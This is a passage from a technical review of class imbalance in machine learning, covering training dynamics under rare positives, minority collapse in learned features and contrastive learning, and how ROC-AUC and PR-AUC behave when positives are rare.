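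When Francazi and colleagues scaled both class gradients to the same length at every step, the drop disappeared and the two times fell to 122 and 17 steps. Some of this gain probably doesn't come from faster learning, because equal gradient lengths also give the positives extra weight, which raises scores and therefore recall at the default threshold.

With small batches, scaling the gradients no longer removed the drop. A class gradient averaged over n cases has random error proportional to 1/√n, so the few positives in a batch give a poor estimate of the right direction. The drop disappeared again when every batch contained equal numbers of both classes.

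### Solutions that lie close together

The early steps mostly reduce the loss on the majority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits the average loss into a part L₁ from the majority and a part L₀ from the minority. It proves that solutions of L₁ can be very close to solutions of the full loss, where a solution is any point at which the gradient is zero.

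The paper's theorem uses a lower bound, δ, on how strongly L₁ curves in every direction near its solutions, and an upper bound, τ, on the gradient and curvature of L₀. Because L₀ is a sum over few cases divided by the total number of cases, τ shrinks as the minority gets rarer. If τ is small enough compared with δ, and some smoothness conditions hold, every majority-only solution has exactly one partner among the full-data solutions, at a distance of at most 4τ/δ. The paper also shows that following the full gradient reduces the majority's loss almost everywhere. The exceptions lie within 2τ/δ of a majority-only solution, where each step helps the minority.

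To measure how far a network's weights move from a majority-only solution when the minority class is added, researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of trucks and cars. Cars made up about 3% of the photographs (roughly 1:32). The researchers trained the network on the trucks alone, then continued training it on all the data. The second stage took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs, but moved the weights by only 0.6% of their overall length. Training can take a long time to cover even a small distance in weights because the gradients near a majority-only solution are tiny.

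The test doesn't quite fit the theorem. Trucks all have the same label, so a network trained on them alone can always lower its loss by becoming more certain that everything is a truck. The bias gradient, which is the average score, therefore never reaches zero, and L₁ has no solution without a penalty on large weights. Bachoc and colleagues discuss such penalties but trained without one. The theorem fits better when the minority is a subgroup and the remaining data still contain both labels.

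The 469-epoch figure also reflects an unlucky start. In a related comparison on the same photographs, a network needed 600 epochs to classify 99% of the training cars correctly when it began at the majority-only point, but only 140 when it began from ordinary random weights. In the random-weights run, overall accuracy reached 99% after about 100 epochs, so stopping there would have been too early, but by much less than the 469 suggests.

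In wider experiments, they measured the delay as the extra epochs the minority class needed to reach 90% training accuracy, as a percentage of the epochs overall accuracy needed to reach 90%. On a ten-class image task, they reduced one class from 5,000 images to 1,500, 500 or 50 and kept all 45,000 images in the other nine. The delay for ResNet-18 was 113%, 164% and 292%, respectively. There was no delay with 4,000 images. Larger networks generally had shorter delays.

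Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, which help with the training data but may not help with new cases. They also trained XGBoost on census records in which the minority, high-income women, made up about 3% of the data. As they added trees, accuracy on these women rose from 55% to 85% in the training set. In the test set, it rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stayed there.

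### What Adam changes

Many people train networks with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. If a gradient is 32 times smaller at every step, the divisor is too, so the update stays the same size.

Kunstner and colleagues study this with a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In their simplest model, every class has its own separate input. With gradient descent, the loss on a class with prevalence π falls in proportion to 1/(πt) after training time t, so a class with a prevalence of 0.78% takes 64 times as long to reach the same loss as one with 50%. With the sign method, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on π. The effect also appeared on an image data set with 10 common classes and about 10,000 rare ones of five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress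 on the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam learned both halves.

They warn that two-class problems differ from problems with thousands of rare classes, which together can make up most of the data and most of the loss. With two classes at 1:99, the rare class makes up 1% of the data, so slow progress on it barely shows in the average loss. The feature gradient is still small, however, so Adam should still help to enlarge it.

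With small batches, Adam only partly corrects for the smaller gradient, because the typical gradient size it divides by includes noise. Suppose the feature is the ideal scorer's, centered on its mean, all scores equal the prevalence, and each batch has 32 examples. At 1:127, the average gradient is 0.011 and its typical size (root mean square) is 0.030. At 1:1, they are 0.37 and 0.38. Adam's average step is therefore about 2.5 times smaller at 1:127 than at 1:1, whereas without Adam's scaling it would be 32 times smaller.

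Adam rescales a gradient that already combines both classes, so it does not remove the initial conflict between them. Where the negatives dominate the sum, they still determine the direction. This probably explains why Bachoc and colleagues found a similar relative delay when they repeated their image experiment with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. For ResNet-18 the delays were 209%, 342% and 465%, longer than with plain SGD, although AdamW often reached the overall accuracy target in fewer epochs.

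### The ratio and the number of positives

Everything so far concerns the speed of training. Whether a high ratio also spoils the final result is a separate matter, and Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, answers it for logistic regression by taking imbalance to its limit. He keeps the positives fixed and lets the number of negatives, N, grow without bound. The intercept, which is the bias under another name, falls without limit, like −ln N. The feature weights usually settle at finite, useful values. If the negatives follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, the weights approach

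$$\beta = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar{x} - \mu_0),$$

where x̄ is the average of the positives.

Owen illustrates this with a single positive at x = 1 and negatives from a standard normal curve, for which the formula gives a weight of 1:

| Negatives | Intercept | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.575 |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.071 |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.011 |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.000 |

In the last row every score is tiny, but the weight remains and the ranking of cases is the same as with 10 negatives. An extreme ratio alone therefore does not make a fully trained model of this kind fail at ranking.

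The number of positives limits how accurate the weights can be. The formula depends on the sample of positives only through their average, so Owen describes the number of positives as the effective sample size. For the ideal scorer's feature, an average over 100 positives has a standard error of 0.1, and so does the estimated weight of 1.466. Increasing the positives from 100 to 400 would halve that error, but increasing the negatives from 1,700 to 12,700 can't bring it below 0.1. This supports Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's view that the absolute number of positives matters more than the ratio.

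The result requires that the negatives surround the average of the positives and that the negatives not include too many extreme values. When Owen drew the negatives from a Cauchy distribution, which produces many extreme values, the weight shrank towards zero as N grew. The weight kept growing when he placed the positives' average outside the range of the negatives.

In the limit, the positives affect the model only through their average, so their arrangement around it makes no difference. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target (about 1:48). He replaced all 608 with a single point at their average and refitted the model. The intercept shifted, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones.

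Positives may come in several kinds, such as two types of fraud that differ from honest payments in opposite ways. Their average may then look like an ordinary payment, in which case a linear model finds neither type. Owen suggests fitting a separate model to each cluster of positives. A neural network's output layer has the same weakness when its input features are fixed and the imbalance is extreme. The hidden layers can avoid the problem by learning features that bring the different kinds of positives together, but they have to learn those features from the same few positives.

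## What happens to a rare class in the network's learned features

Imbalance can also distort the features a network learns. Most of the theory concerns several rare classes merging with each other, and only some of it applies to a binary task.

### Features as free variables

The hidden layers of a deep network are too complicated to analyse directly, so theorists often use a free-feature model, also called the unconstrained features model or the layer-peeled model. It keeps only the output layer and treats the features of each training case as variables to optimise. Theorists justify this on the grounds that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, so its hidden layers could produce any features for each training case.

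Without some limit, the loss could keep falling as the features and weights grew longer. The model therefore penalises their size, which stands in for weight decay, the penalty on large weights that most people use in training. A common version minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}_i + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2,$$

where N is the number of training cases, W holds the output weights, H holds the features of all cases, and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The constants λ_W and λ_H set the strength of the penalties.

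Fang and colleagues prove that, in the best solution for balanced data, all cases of a class share one feature vector. The vectors for different classes have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as wide as possible. With K classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(K − 1), so two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and ten are about 96° apart. Researchers had already seen this pattern, called neural collapse, in trained networks.

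### How rare classes merge

Class imbalance can make a network merge rare classes in its learned features. Suppose that 1% of the leaves in a data set have rust or blight, in equal numbers, and the rest are healthy. If a network recognises sick leaves but can't tell the two diseases apart, its loss on each sick leaf is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over all leaves, the increase is only about 0.007. Separating the diseases requires longer weight and feature vectors, which increases the regularisation penalty. If that increase exceeds 0.007, merging the diseases gives the lowest total of loss and penalty.

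Fang and colleagues found this minority collapse by solving the model numerically. As the common classes grew larger relative to the rare ones, the angle between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank, reaching zero at a finite size ratio. They proved only that the vectors merge in the limit of infinite imbalance.

They then trained two kinds of image network, VGG and ResNet, for 350 epochs on ten-class data sets with three, five or seven common classes. The rare classes' weight vectors merged, and for VGG the model predicted the ratio at which this happened very well, but they took the size limits for that prediction from the trained networks. With seven common classes, the vectors in ResNet-18 merged only at ratios of 3,000 on one data set and 5,000 on the other, which left two images and one image per rare class, respectively.

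In another test, they kept five or six images per rare class and raised the number per common class to a thousand times that. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, in one case to 5.5%, even though no rare images had been removed. Merging explains only part of this drop, because the networks also labelled many rare images as common classes, which a shifted decision boundary can cause without any merging.

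### Exact thresholds

In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, Hong and Ling (2023) later proved that rare classes merge once each has fewer than N²λ_Wλ_H cases. Their theorem requires at least two common and two rare classes.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, restrict features to zero or above, as in networks whose last hidden layer uses the common ReLU function. They prove that the features of class k shrink to zero if its number of cases, n_k, satisfies

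$$n_k \le \frac{K}{K-1}\,N^2 \lambda_W \lambda_H.$$

All classes below this bound get the same weight vector.

Hong and Ling tested their threshold with ResNet-18 on five common classes of 500 images and five rare classes of 100, training for 2,000 epochs. Their theory predicted that the rare classes would merge once the square root of λ_Wλ_H exceeded 0.0033, and they merged at that value. With a stronger penalty of 0.005, merging began when the common classes had only about 300 images each, a rare-to-common ratio of 1:3, so the penalty can matter as much as the class ratio.

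These penalties were very strong. A square root of 0.0033 means a product λ_Wλ_H of about 10⁻⁵, while Dang and colleagues used products of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ in their main image experiments. Both groups also added an explicit penalty on the features. Ordinary training has only weight decay, which limits the features indirectly, so λ_H can't be read from its settings.

### One rare class

The bound of Dang and colleagues also holds for two classes, where it becomes n ≤ 2N²λ_Wλ_H. Their model has no bias, so when the positives' features are zero, both of their logits are zero and they score exactly 0.5. The negatives still have nonzero features and score lower. At the point where the positives' features vanish, the negatives score 0.12 at a class ratio of 1:17 and 0.04 at 1:127. The network still ranks every training positive above every training negative, so ROC-AUC on the training set is 1.

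With a bias, the calculation starts from a network whose features are all zero and whose cases all have the score p. Raising the positives' logits by a small amount lowers the average loss by n(1 − p)/N per unit. The cheapest combination of weights and features that does this adds a penalty of √(nλ_Wλ_H/2) per unit. The positives' features therefore stay at zero if

$$n(1-p)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H.$$

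Without a bias, p is 0.5 and this is the bound of Dang and colleagues. With an unpenalised bias, p is the prevalence. The negatives' features then stay at zero too, because moving them would reduce the loss even less, so every case gets the same score and the classifier cannot rank cases at all.

For data sets with 100 positives, collapse requires a product λ_Wλ_H of at least:

| | 1:17 (N = 1,800) | 1:127 (N = 12,800) |
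|---|---|---|
| **No bias:** positives' features vanish | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Unpenalised bias:** all scores equal the prevalence | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

(These values are for one logit per class. A network with a single logit needs half as much.)

Even the lowest value is about 30 times the larger product that Dang and colleagues used. With penalties like theirs, collapse would not occur on either data set. If a binary classifier trained on data of this size ranks cases badly, excessive regularisation is probably not the reason.

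The bound contains N² because the formula averages the loss over all cases but sums the feature penalty, so the penalty gains weight as the data set grows. With λ_Wλ_H = 10⁻⁸ and an unpenalised bias, a data set at 1:127 would collapse at about 1.5 million cases, even though 12,000 of them are positive. If the feature penalty were also averaged, the bound would depend only on the prevalence. Hong and Ling instead weaken the penalties as N grows, keeping N√(λ_Wλ_H) constant, and prove that the symmetric arrangement then returns in the limit, at any fixed class ratio. Whether more data at the same ratio helps in this model therefore depends on how the penalties scale with N.

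### Collapse in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains the features before the network has an output layer. In its supervised form, the loss pulls the feature vectors of same-class cases together and pushes those of different classes apart. A simple classifier then learns from the finished features.

Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, tested this on binary tasks. They built three data sets of nature photographs with 50%, 5% or 1% positives, keeping the total number of images fixed at between 9,000 and 15,000. They trained a ResNet-50 for 350 epochs, then fitted a linear classifier to its features using a small balanced sample. The table gives accuracy in per cent on balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%:

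| Data set and share of positives | Supervised contrastive | Cross-entropy, weighted by class | Supervised Minority (new) | Supervised Prototypes (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, 50% | 93.7 | 81.1 | – | 95.1 |
| Plants, 5% | 56.2 | 61.4 | 89.8 | 88.7 |
| Plants, 1% | 54.4 | 60.1 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| Insects, 50% | 93.3 | 82.4 | – | 93.0 |
| Insects, 5% | 62.6 | 63.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Insects, 1% | 56.4 | 62.8 | 78.8 | 73.7 |
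| Mammals, 50% | 80.8 | 70.7 | – | 82.9 |
| Mammals, 5% | 54.4 | 61.9 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Mammals, 1% | 56.9 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 73.0 |

On balanced data, supervised contrastive learning beat weighted cross-entropy by at least 10 points on all three data sets. With 5% or 1% positives, it fell to between 54% and 63%, below cross-entropy. The features of nearly all images had moved into one small region, where an image's nearest neighbours were almost as likely to belong to the other class as to its own. A badly placed threshold can't explain the drop, because the final classifier was trained on balanced data. A shortage of positives can't fully explain it either, because the two new methods did much better with the same images.

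The contrastive method falls behind cross-entropy at around 20% positives according to the paper's main text, but between 10% and 7.5% according to the supplement. On four medical data sets, it did clearly worse than cross-entropy only on the most imbalanced one, heart scans with about 4% infarctions. Its ROC-AUC there was 0.62, compared with 0.72 for cross-entropy and 0.78 for both new methods.

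The likely cause is how the loss treats the common class. For each image, the loss converts the similarities to all other images in the batch into shares that add up to 1, and it is lowest when same-class images split the whole total equally. An untrained ResNet-50 gives all images almost the same features, so the shares start out nearly equal. In a batch with 17 negatives per positive, other negatives therefore already hold about 94% of the total for each negative image, and the loss for that image is already close to its minimum. Mildenberger and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gradient that shrinks as an image's own class fills more of the batch. The proof assumes that the features are still close together, so it explains how training can get stuck there, but not why that would be the best solution.

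Both fixes weaken this effect. Supervised Minority uses labels only for the positives and pulls each negative only towards an altered copy of itself. Supervised Prototypes pulls each class towards its own fixed point, opposite the other's, but stops pulling an image once it is fairly close. In a test on the insects with 5% positives, the researchers gradually restored the pull between negatives. Accuracy fell from 84% with no pull to 80% at 90% strength and 64% at 99%. Larger batches also made the standard method worse because they add more images of the same class.

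*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that comparing each case with a larger number of other cases usually helps at imbalance ratios of 50 and 100. This need not conflict with the batch-size result, because the finding is about the cases that the loss pushes away, not the same-class cases that it pulls closer.

### What the best contrastive solution looks like

In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) apply the free-feature model to a broad family of contrastive losses. They prove that with K classes, the best feature vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. With two classes, the best features therefore lie on a line, and the loss is lowest when the classes sit at opposite ends, whatever the class ratio. These losses differ in detail from the one Mildenberger and colleagues used,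 but the result suggests that the binary collapse is a failure of training rather than a property of the best solution.

With three or more classes, the solution that minimizes the loss can merge the rare ones. For one common class and several equally rare classes, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a widely used loss called InfoNCE merges all the rare classes if the common class makes up at least 92.9% of the data. The limit rises to 94.4%, or 17 common cases for every rare one, if the loss pushes each case away only from cases in other classes. Rare classes can also merge below these limits. In a test with 2,700 photographs of the common class and 150 of each of two rare classes, the rare classes merged although the common class made up only 90% of the data.

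The result also depends on the network's design. If the features can't be negative, the best arrangement puts all classes at right angles whatever the class ratio, so none merge. Changing the loss can also help. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that a softer weighting of different-class pairs kept ten classes of unequal size evenly spaced, though the largest class was only ten times the size of the smallest.

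### How well the model describes ordinary training

The free-feature model describes the end point of training, but many networks stop training well before they reach it. Rare classes reach it last because their part of the loss falls slowly. *IConE* (2026), a paper on preventing collapse in contrastive-style training, offers the hypothesis that cross-entropy needs prolonged training to separate classes widely.

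Even after long training, networks don't always match the theory. After 1,000 epochs, one VGG network's class-average logits differed from the predicted values by about 4% on mildly imbalanced data, and another's differed by about 10% on more imbalanced data. Hong and Ling conclude that their theory only partly explains real networks. They also cite experiments in which each class's features gathered at a single point for training images but not for test images.

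A well-separated arrangement of the training classes does not guarantee good results on new cases. In the free-feature model, copying each rare case until all classes are equally large restores the symmetric arrangement. But when Fang and colleagues tried this on networks with a class ratio of 1:1,000, test accuracy was never highest with the full 1,000 copies.

For rare-positive tasks, the model's biggest limitation is that it leaves out the inputs. It can place two nearly identical scans at opposite ends of the feature space if their labels differ. A real network can do this only by memorising training cases, which is a form of overfitting. The ideal scorer misses positives because their inputs resemble those of negatives, and a model with free features doesn't include this overlap.

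## What ROC-AUC and PR-AUC measure when positives are rare

When some positives look like negatives, no classifier can score every positive above every negative. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are the usual summaries of how well a classifier's scores rank the cases, and they can differ widely when positives are rare. The ideal scorer has a ROC-AUC of 0.85 at every class ratio, but its PR-AUC falls from about 0.85 on balanced data to 0.34 at 1:17 and 0.09 at 1:127.

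### Why precision depends on the class ratio

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. Each rate uses only one class, so adding 11,000 negatives of the same kind to a test set with 1,700 negatives does not change the rates, the curve, or the area under it (ROC-AUC), except by chance.

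The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, changes with the class ratio because precision compares counts from both classes. Precision is recall/(recall + k × false positive rate), as given earlier. A recall of 0.8 with a false positive rate of 0.1 therefore gives a precision of 0.89 at a class ratio of 1:1, 0.32 at 1:17 and 0.06 at 1:127.

The formula can also be used to predict a precision-recall curve at an untested class ratio. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tried this with a simple classifier on artificial data. He measured recall and false positive rate on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used them to predict the curve for a test set with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the measured curve. This works as long as only the numbers of positives and negatives change. If the new negatives are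 harder to tell from positives than the old ones, the false positive rate and the ROC curve change too.

### Two rankings with the same ROC-AUC

ROC-AUC is the share of negatives ranked below a positive, averaged over all positives, so very different rankings can have the same ROC-AUC. The next two rankings both have a ROC-AUC of 0.80.

In ranking A, the positives are spread evenly among the top 40% of negatives, so the average positive has 20% of all negatives above it. At a ratio of 1:17, 100 positives are mixed evenly with 680 negatives, or 6.8 negatives per positive. Precision is therefore 1/7.8, or 0.128, at every level of recall, and PR-AUC is also 0.128. At 1:127, there are 50.8 negatives per positive, and PR-AUC is 0.019.

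In ranking B, 60% of the positives rank above every negative, and the other 40% are spread evenly among the negatives. ROC-AUC is again 0.80 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). Precision is 1 until recall reaches 60%, then drops sharply as false positives accumulate. The top group contributes 0.6 to PR-AUC, and the remaining positives add little.

| Class ratio | PR-AUC of ranking A | PR-AUC of ranking B |
|---|---|---|
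| 1:1 | 0.714 | 0.862 |
| 1:17 | 0.128 | 0.655 |
| 1:127 | 0.019 | 0.611 |

When there is one positive for every 127 negatives, a reader can't tell from a ROC-AUC of 0.80 alone whether a classifier's highest-scored predictions are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

The full ROC curve does contain this information. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for a given data set, the two curves are made of the same confusion matrices. If the numbers of positives and negatives are known, a point on either curve determines all four cells. (The exception is a recall of zero, where precision doesn't reveal the number of false positives.)

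They also proved that one classifier's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. This is because, at equal recall, the classifier with fewer false positives has both a lower false positive rate and higher precision. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can therefore rank the two classifiers differently only if the curves cross.

The curves of A and B cross at a recall of 71%. With 100 positives and 12,700 negatives, finding 60 positives produces about 3,050 false alarms with ranking A and none with ranking B. Finding 90 produces about 4,570 with A and about 9,530 with B. Which ranking is better depends on how many positives one needs to find, and neither area accounts for that.

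Davis and Goadrich constructed an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which the ranking with the higher ROC-AUC has the lower PR-AUC. One ranking puts over half the positives near the top and has a ROC-AUC of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514. The other has a ROC-AUC of 0.875 but a PR-AUC of only 0.038.

### Joining the points

A test set gives a finite number of points on each curve, so software has to interpolate between them. Straight lines are correct for ROC curves because a classifier can reach any point on the line between two thresholds' points by choosing randomly between those thresholds for each case.

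Connecting points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines is incorrect and usually overestimates precision. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives in which one threshold yields 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and the next yields 10 true positives and 30 false positives. Between the two thresholds, each additional true positive comes with five more false positives on average. At 8 true positives there would therefore be 20 false positives and a precision of 0.286, whereas a straight line would give 0.35.

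The error can be much larger. Their extreme case has 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, about 1:130. The classifier's curve has a single useful point, at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1, and past that point the classifier does no better than chance. The correct area under the precision-recall curve is 0.031, but drawing a straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives 0.50.

A fully collapsed network that gives every case the same score can also get an inflated PR-AUC. Its only real point on the precision-recall plot is where it calls every case positive, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. Many plots add a starting point at recall 0 and precision 1. The area under a straight line between these two points is 0.53 at 1:17 and 0.50 at 1:127, where a genuine PR-AUC of 0.50 would be an excellent result.

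Average precision avoids the problem by using steps. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula,

$$\text{PR-AUC} = \sum_k (r_k - r_{k-1})\,p_k,$$

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive levels of recall (r₀ is 0) and p_k is the precision at level k. If no scores are tied, this is the mean of the precision at each positive, counting down from the top. In the earlier example of decision collapse with ten cases, the two positives rank first and third, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. For the constant network there is only one step, and the result is the prevalence, as it should be.

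### A low PR-AUC is not the same as chance

If a classifier ranks cases at random, its recall and false positive rate are equal at every threshold. With k negatives per positive, its precision is then 1/(1 + k), which is the prevalence. The no-skill level of PR-AUC is therefore 0.056 at 1:17 and 0.0078 at 1:127, not 0.5.

Dividing PR-AUC by the prevalence gives the lift, which is 1 for no skill:

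| Class ratio | Lowest possible PR-AUC | No-skill PR-AUC | PR-AUC of the ideal scorer | Its lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.307 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1:17 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.34 | 6 | 18 |
| 1:127 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.09 | 11 | 128 |

With one positive per 127 negatives, a PR-AUC of 0.09 and a ROC-AUC of 0.85 describe the same ranking. The PR-AUC looks much worse, but no classifier could do better with the same evidence. Even the PR-AUC of 0.038 in Davis and Goadrich's example is nearly four times the no-skill level.

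The column of lowest values comes from Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*. The worst possible ranking puts every negative above every positive. Even then precision isn't zero once the classifier starts finding positives, because the number of false positives can't exceed the number of negatives. With recall r, precision is at least r/(r + k). The area under this curve is the minimum PR-AUC:

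$$\text{PR-AUC}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi},$$

where π is the prevalence. On balanced data, a perfectly wrong classifier gets 0.307 for free. With rare positives the minimum is about half the prevalence and hardly matters in practice.

The minimum possible PR-AUC depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, which matters when people compare PR-AUCs from data with different ratios. Boyd and colleagues tested a model, which predicts who advises whom in a university department, at two ratios. Its PR-AUC was 0.851 on a test set thinned to 1:1 and 0.330 on the original test set, at 1:24. They propose subtracting the minimum and rescaling so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1, but this only narrowed the gap, to 0.785 against 0.316.

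Lift also depends on the class ratio. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 cases at ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median ROC-AUC stayed constant as positives became rarer, while its PR-AUC fell steeply. Subtracting the no-skill level from PR-AUC, dividing by it or rescaling between it and 1 did not remove the effect of the ratio. A lift means little without the prevalence, because the ideal scorer's lift rises from 1.7 to 11 although its ability to separate the classes never changes.

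PR-AUC is near chance when the lift is close to 1. A ranking that fails in the strict sense has a lift near 1 and a ROC-AUC near 0.5. Ranking A is better than chance, with a lift of 2.3 at 1:17 and 2.5 at 1:127, but it would be useless to someone who needs reliable positive calls.

The two signs can disagree. In Davis and Goadrich's extreme case, where 2% of the positives come first and the rest are in random order, the ROC-AUC would be about 0.51, but the lift would be about 4. The lift alone would not show that such a classifier detects only a small, obvious kind of positive and cannot distinguish the others from negatives.

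### What a small number of positives does to both areas

The no-skill levels are averages for large samples. With few positives, average precision tends to come out higher than the prevalence even for a random ranking, because a single positive that lands near the top by luck raises it a lot. Averaged over all possible orders of n cases with m positives, it is

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1} + \frac{n-m}{n(n-1)}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

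With 100 positives, this corresponds to a lift of 1.07 at 1:17 and 1.09 at 1:127, which is close enough to 1. With ten positives, the lift is 1.45 at 1:17 and 1.67 at 1:127, so a reported lift of 1.5 on ten positives is no evidence of skill. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the average precision each time is an easy way to find the right baseline for a particular test set.

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the uncertainty can be. The researchers trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on blood tests to predict which complications cancer patients would develop within two years. For myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, the ROC-AUC was 0.71 and the lift was 6.1, the highest of the eight outcome groups, with a 95% interval from 1.9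 to 15.1. Among patients with ovarian cancer, the ROC-AUC was 0.93 and the lift was 20.2, but among those with multiple myeloma they were 0.50 and 1.3, indistinguishable from chance. Lübberstedt and colleagues report 21 cases and say this is too few for stable estimates.

Lifts are hard to compare between outcomes of different prevalence. In the same results, fungal infections had an ROC-AUC of 0.75, higher than that of the bone marrow disorders, but a lift of only 3.1. Bacterial infections affected 26% of the test cases, so even a perfect ranking could not have had a lift above 3.8.

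The uncertainty in ROC-AUC comes mostly from the positives too. For the ideal scorer, the share of negatives that a positive outranks has a standard deviation of about 0.18 across positives. The standard error of ROC-AUC is therefore about 0.02 with 100 positives and 0.06 with ten. Adding thousands of negatives barely reduces it.

Precision is also hard to estimate at the top of the ranking, where it depends on a handful of cases. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) relates the uncertainty in precision to the relative errors in recall and in the false positive rate. To a first approximation, if precision is p, a relative error of 10% in either rate shifts precision by 10% of p(1 − p). At 1:127, the ideal scorer raises about 12 false alarms by the time it has found 5 of 100 positives. Its precision is then 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.11, so another test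 set of the same size could easily show 0.20 or 0.40. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) warns that performance curves are very jagged with 10 to 100 positives. With so few positives, a small difference in PR-AUC between two classifiers is weak evidence that either is better.

### How each area weights false positives

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two areas in a common form. Take the score t of each positive in turn, find the false positive rate at that threshold, and average over the positives:

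$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],$$

$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\operatorname{mean}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

The denominator in the second line is the firing rate, the share of all cases with scores above t. The formula follows from the definition of precision, since (1 − π) × FPR(t) divided by the firing rate is the share of positive calls that are false. ROC-AUC counts every false positive equally, whereas PR-AUC gives far more weight to those at the top of the ranking because it divides by the firing rate, which is tiny there.

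Their second theorem applies this to the smallest possible improvement, which swaps a positive with a negative ranked directly above it. With 100 positives and 1,700 negatives, each such swap raises ROC-AUC by 1/170,000, wherever it happens. For average precision, suppose the positive is the m-th from the top and moves from rank i + 1 to rank i. Its precision rises from m/(i + 1) to m/i, so the average over 100 positives gains

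$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{m}{i(i+1)}.$$

With 100 positives, moving the first positive from rank 2 to rank 1 raises average precision by 0.005, about 1,600 times as much as the 0.0000032 gained by moving the 80th positive from rank 500 to rank 499.

A swap at a higher score raises PR-AUC more than one at a lower score if precision never rises down the ranking. In most useful classifiers precision falls down the ranking, so the rule generally holds, but McDermott and colleagues overstate it by saying that it always does. Suppose a ranking has nine negatives first, then five positives, one negative and one positive. Swapping the last pair raises average precision by 0.0042, while swapping the ninth negative with the first positive raises it by only 0.0019.

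The third theorem concerns two groups of people in the same data. If positives become ever rarer in one group, and that group's scores are correct probabilities, the swap that would raise PR-AUC most almost certainly involves two people from the other group. This is because the rare-positive group mostly has low scores, and PR-AUC rises little when a swap improves the ranking there. ROC-AUC rises by the same amount for a swap in either group. Choosing models by PR-AUC may therefore lead to one that works better for the group in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues also found this effect in simulations and, less consistently, in real data. Because the theorem describes a limit, it doesn't give the size of the effect when positives are only moderately rarer in one group.

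### Whether rare positives call for PR-AUC

Many papers recommend PR-AUC whenever positives are rare. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the false positive rate divides false positives by a very large number of negatives, so it can stay low even when there are many false positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that the common class may dominate ROC-AUC, so that even a large improvement on the rare class hardly changes it.

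McDermott and colleagues reject the general recommendation to use PR-AUC when positives are rare. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter to the people using the classifier. They recommend ROC-AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, for screening where missing a case is very harmful, and for sharing out a scarce resource fairly between groups. They recommend PR-AUC when false positives are expensive, only the top-ranked cases matter and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. Some critics complain that ROC-AUC looks misleadingly high, but McDermott and colleagues reply that a metric's level doesn't matter for choosing between models, only whether it rewards the right improvements.

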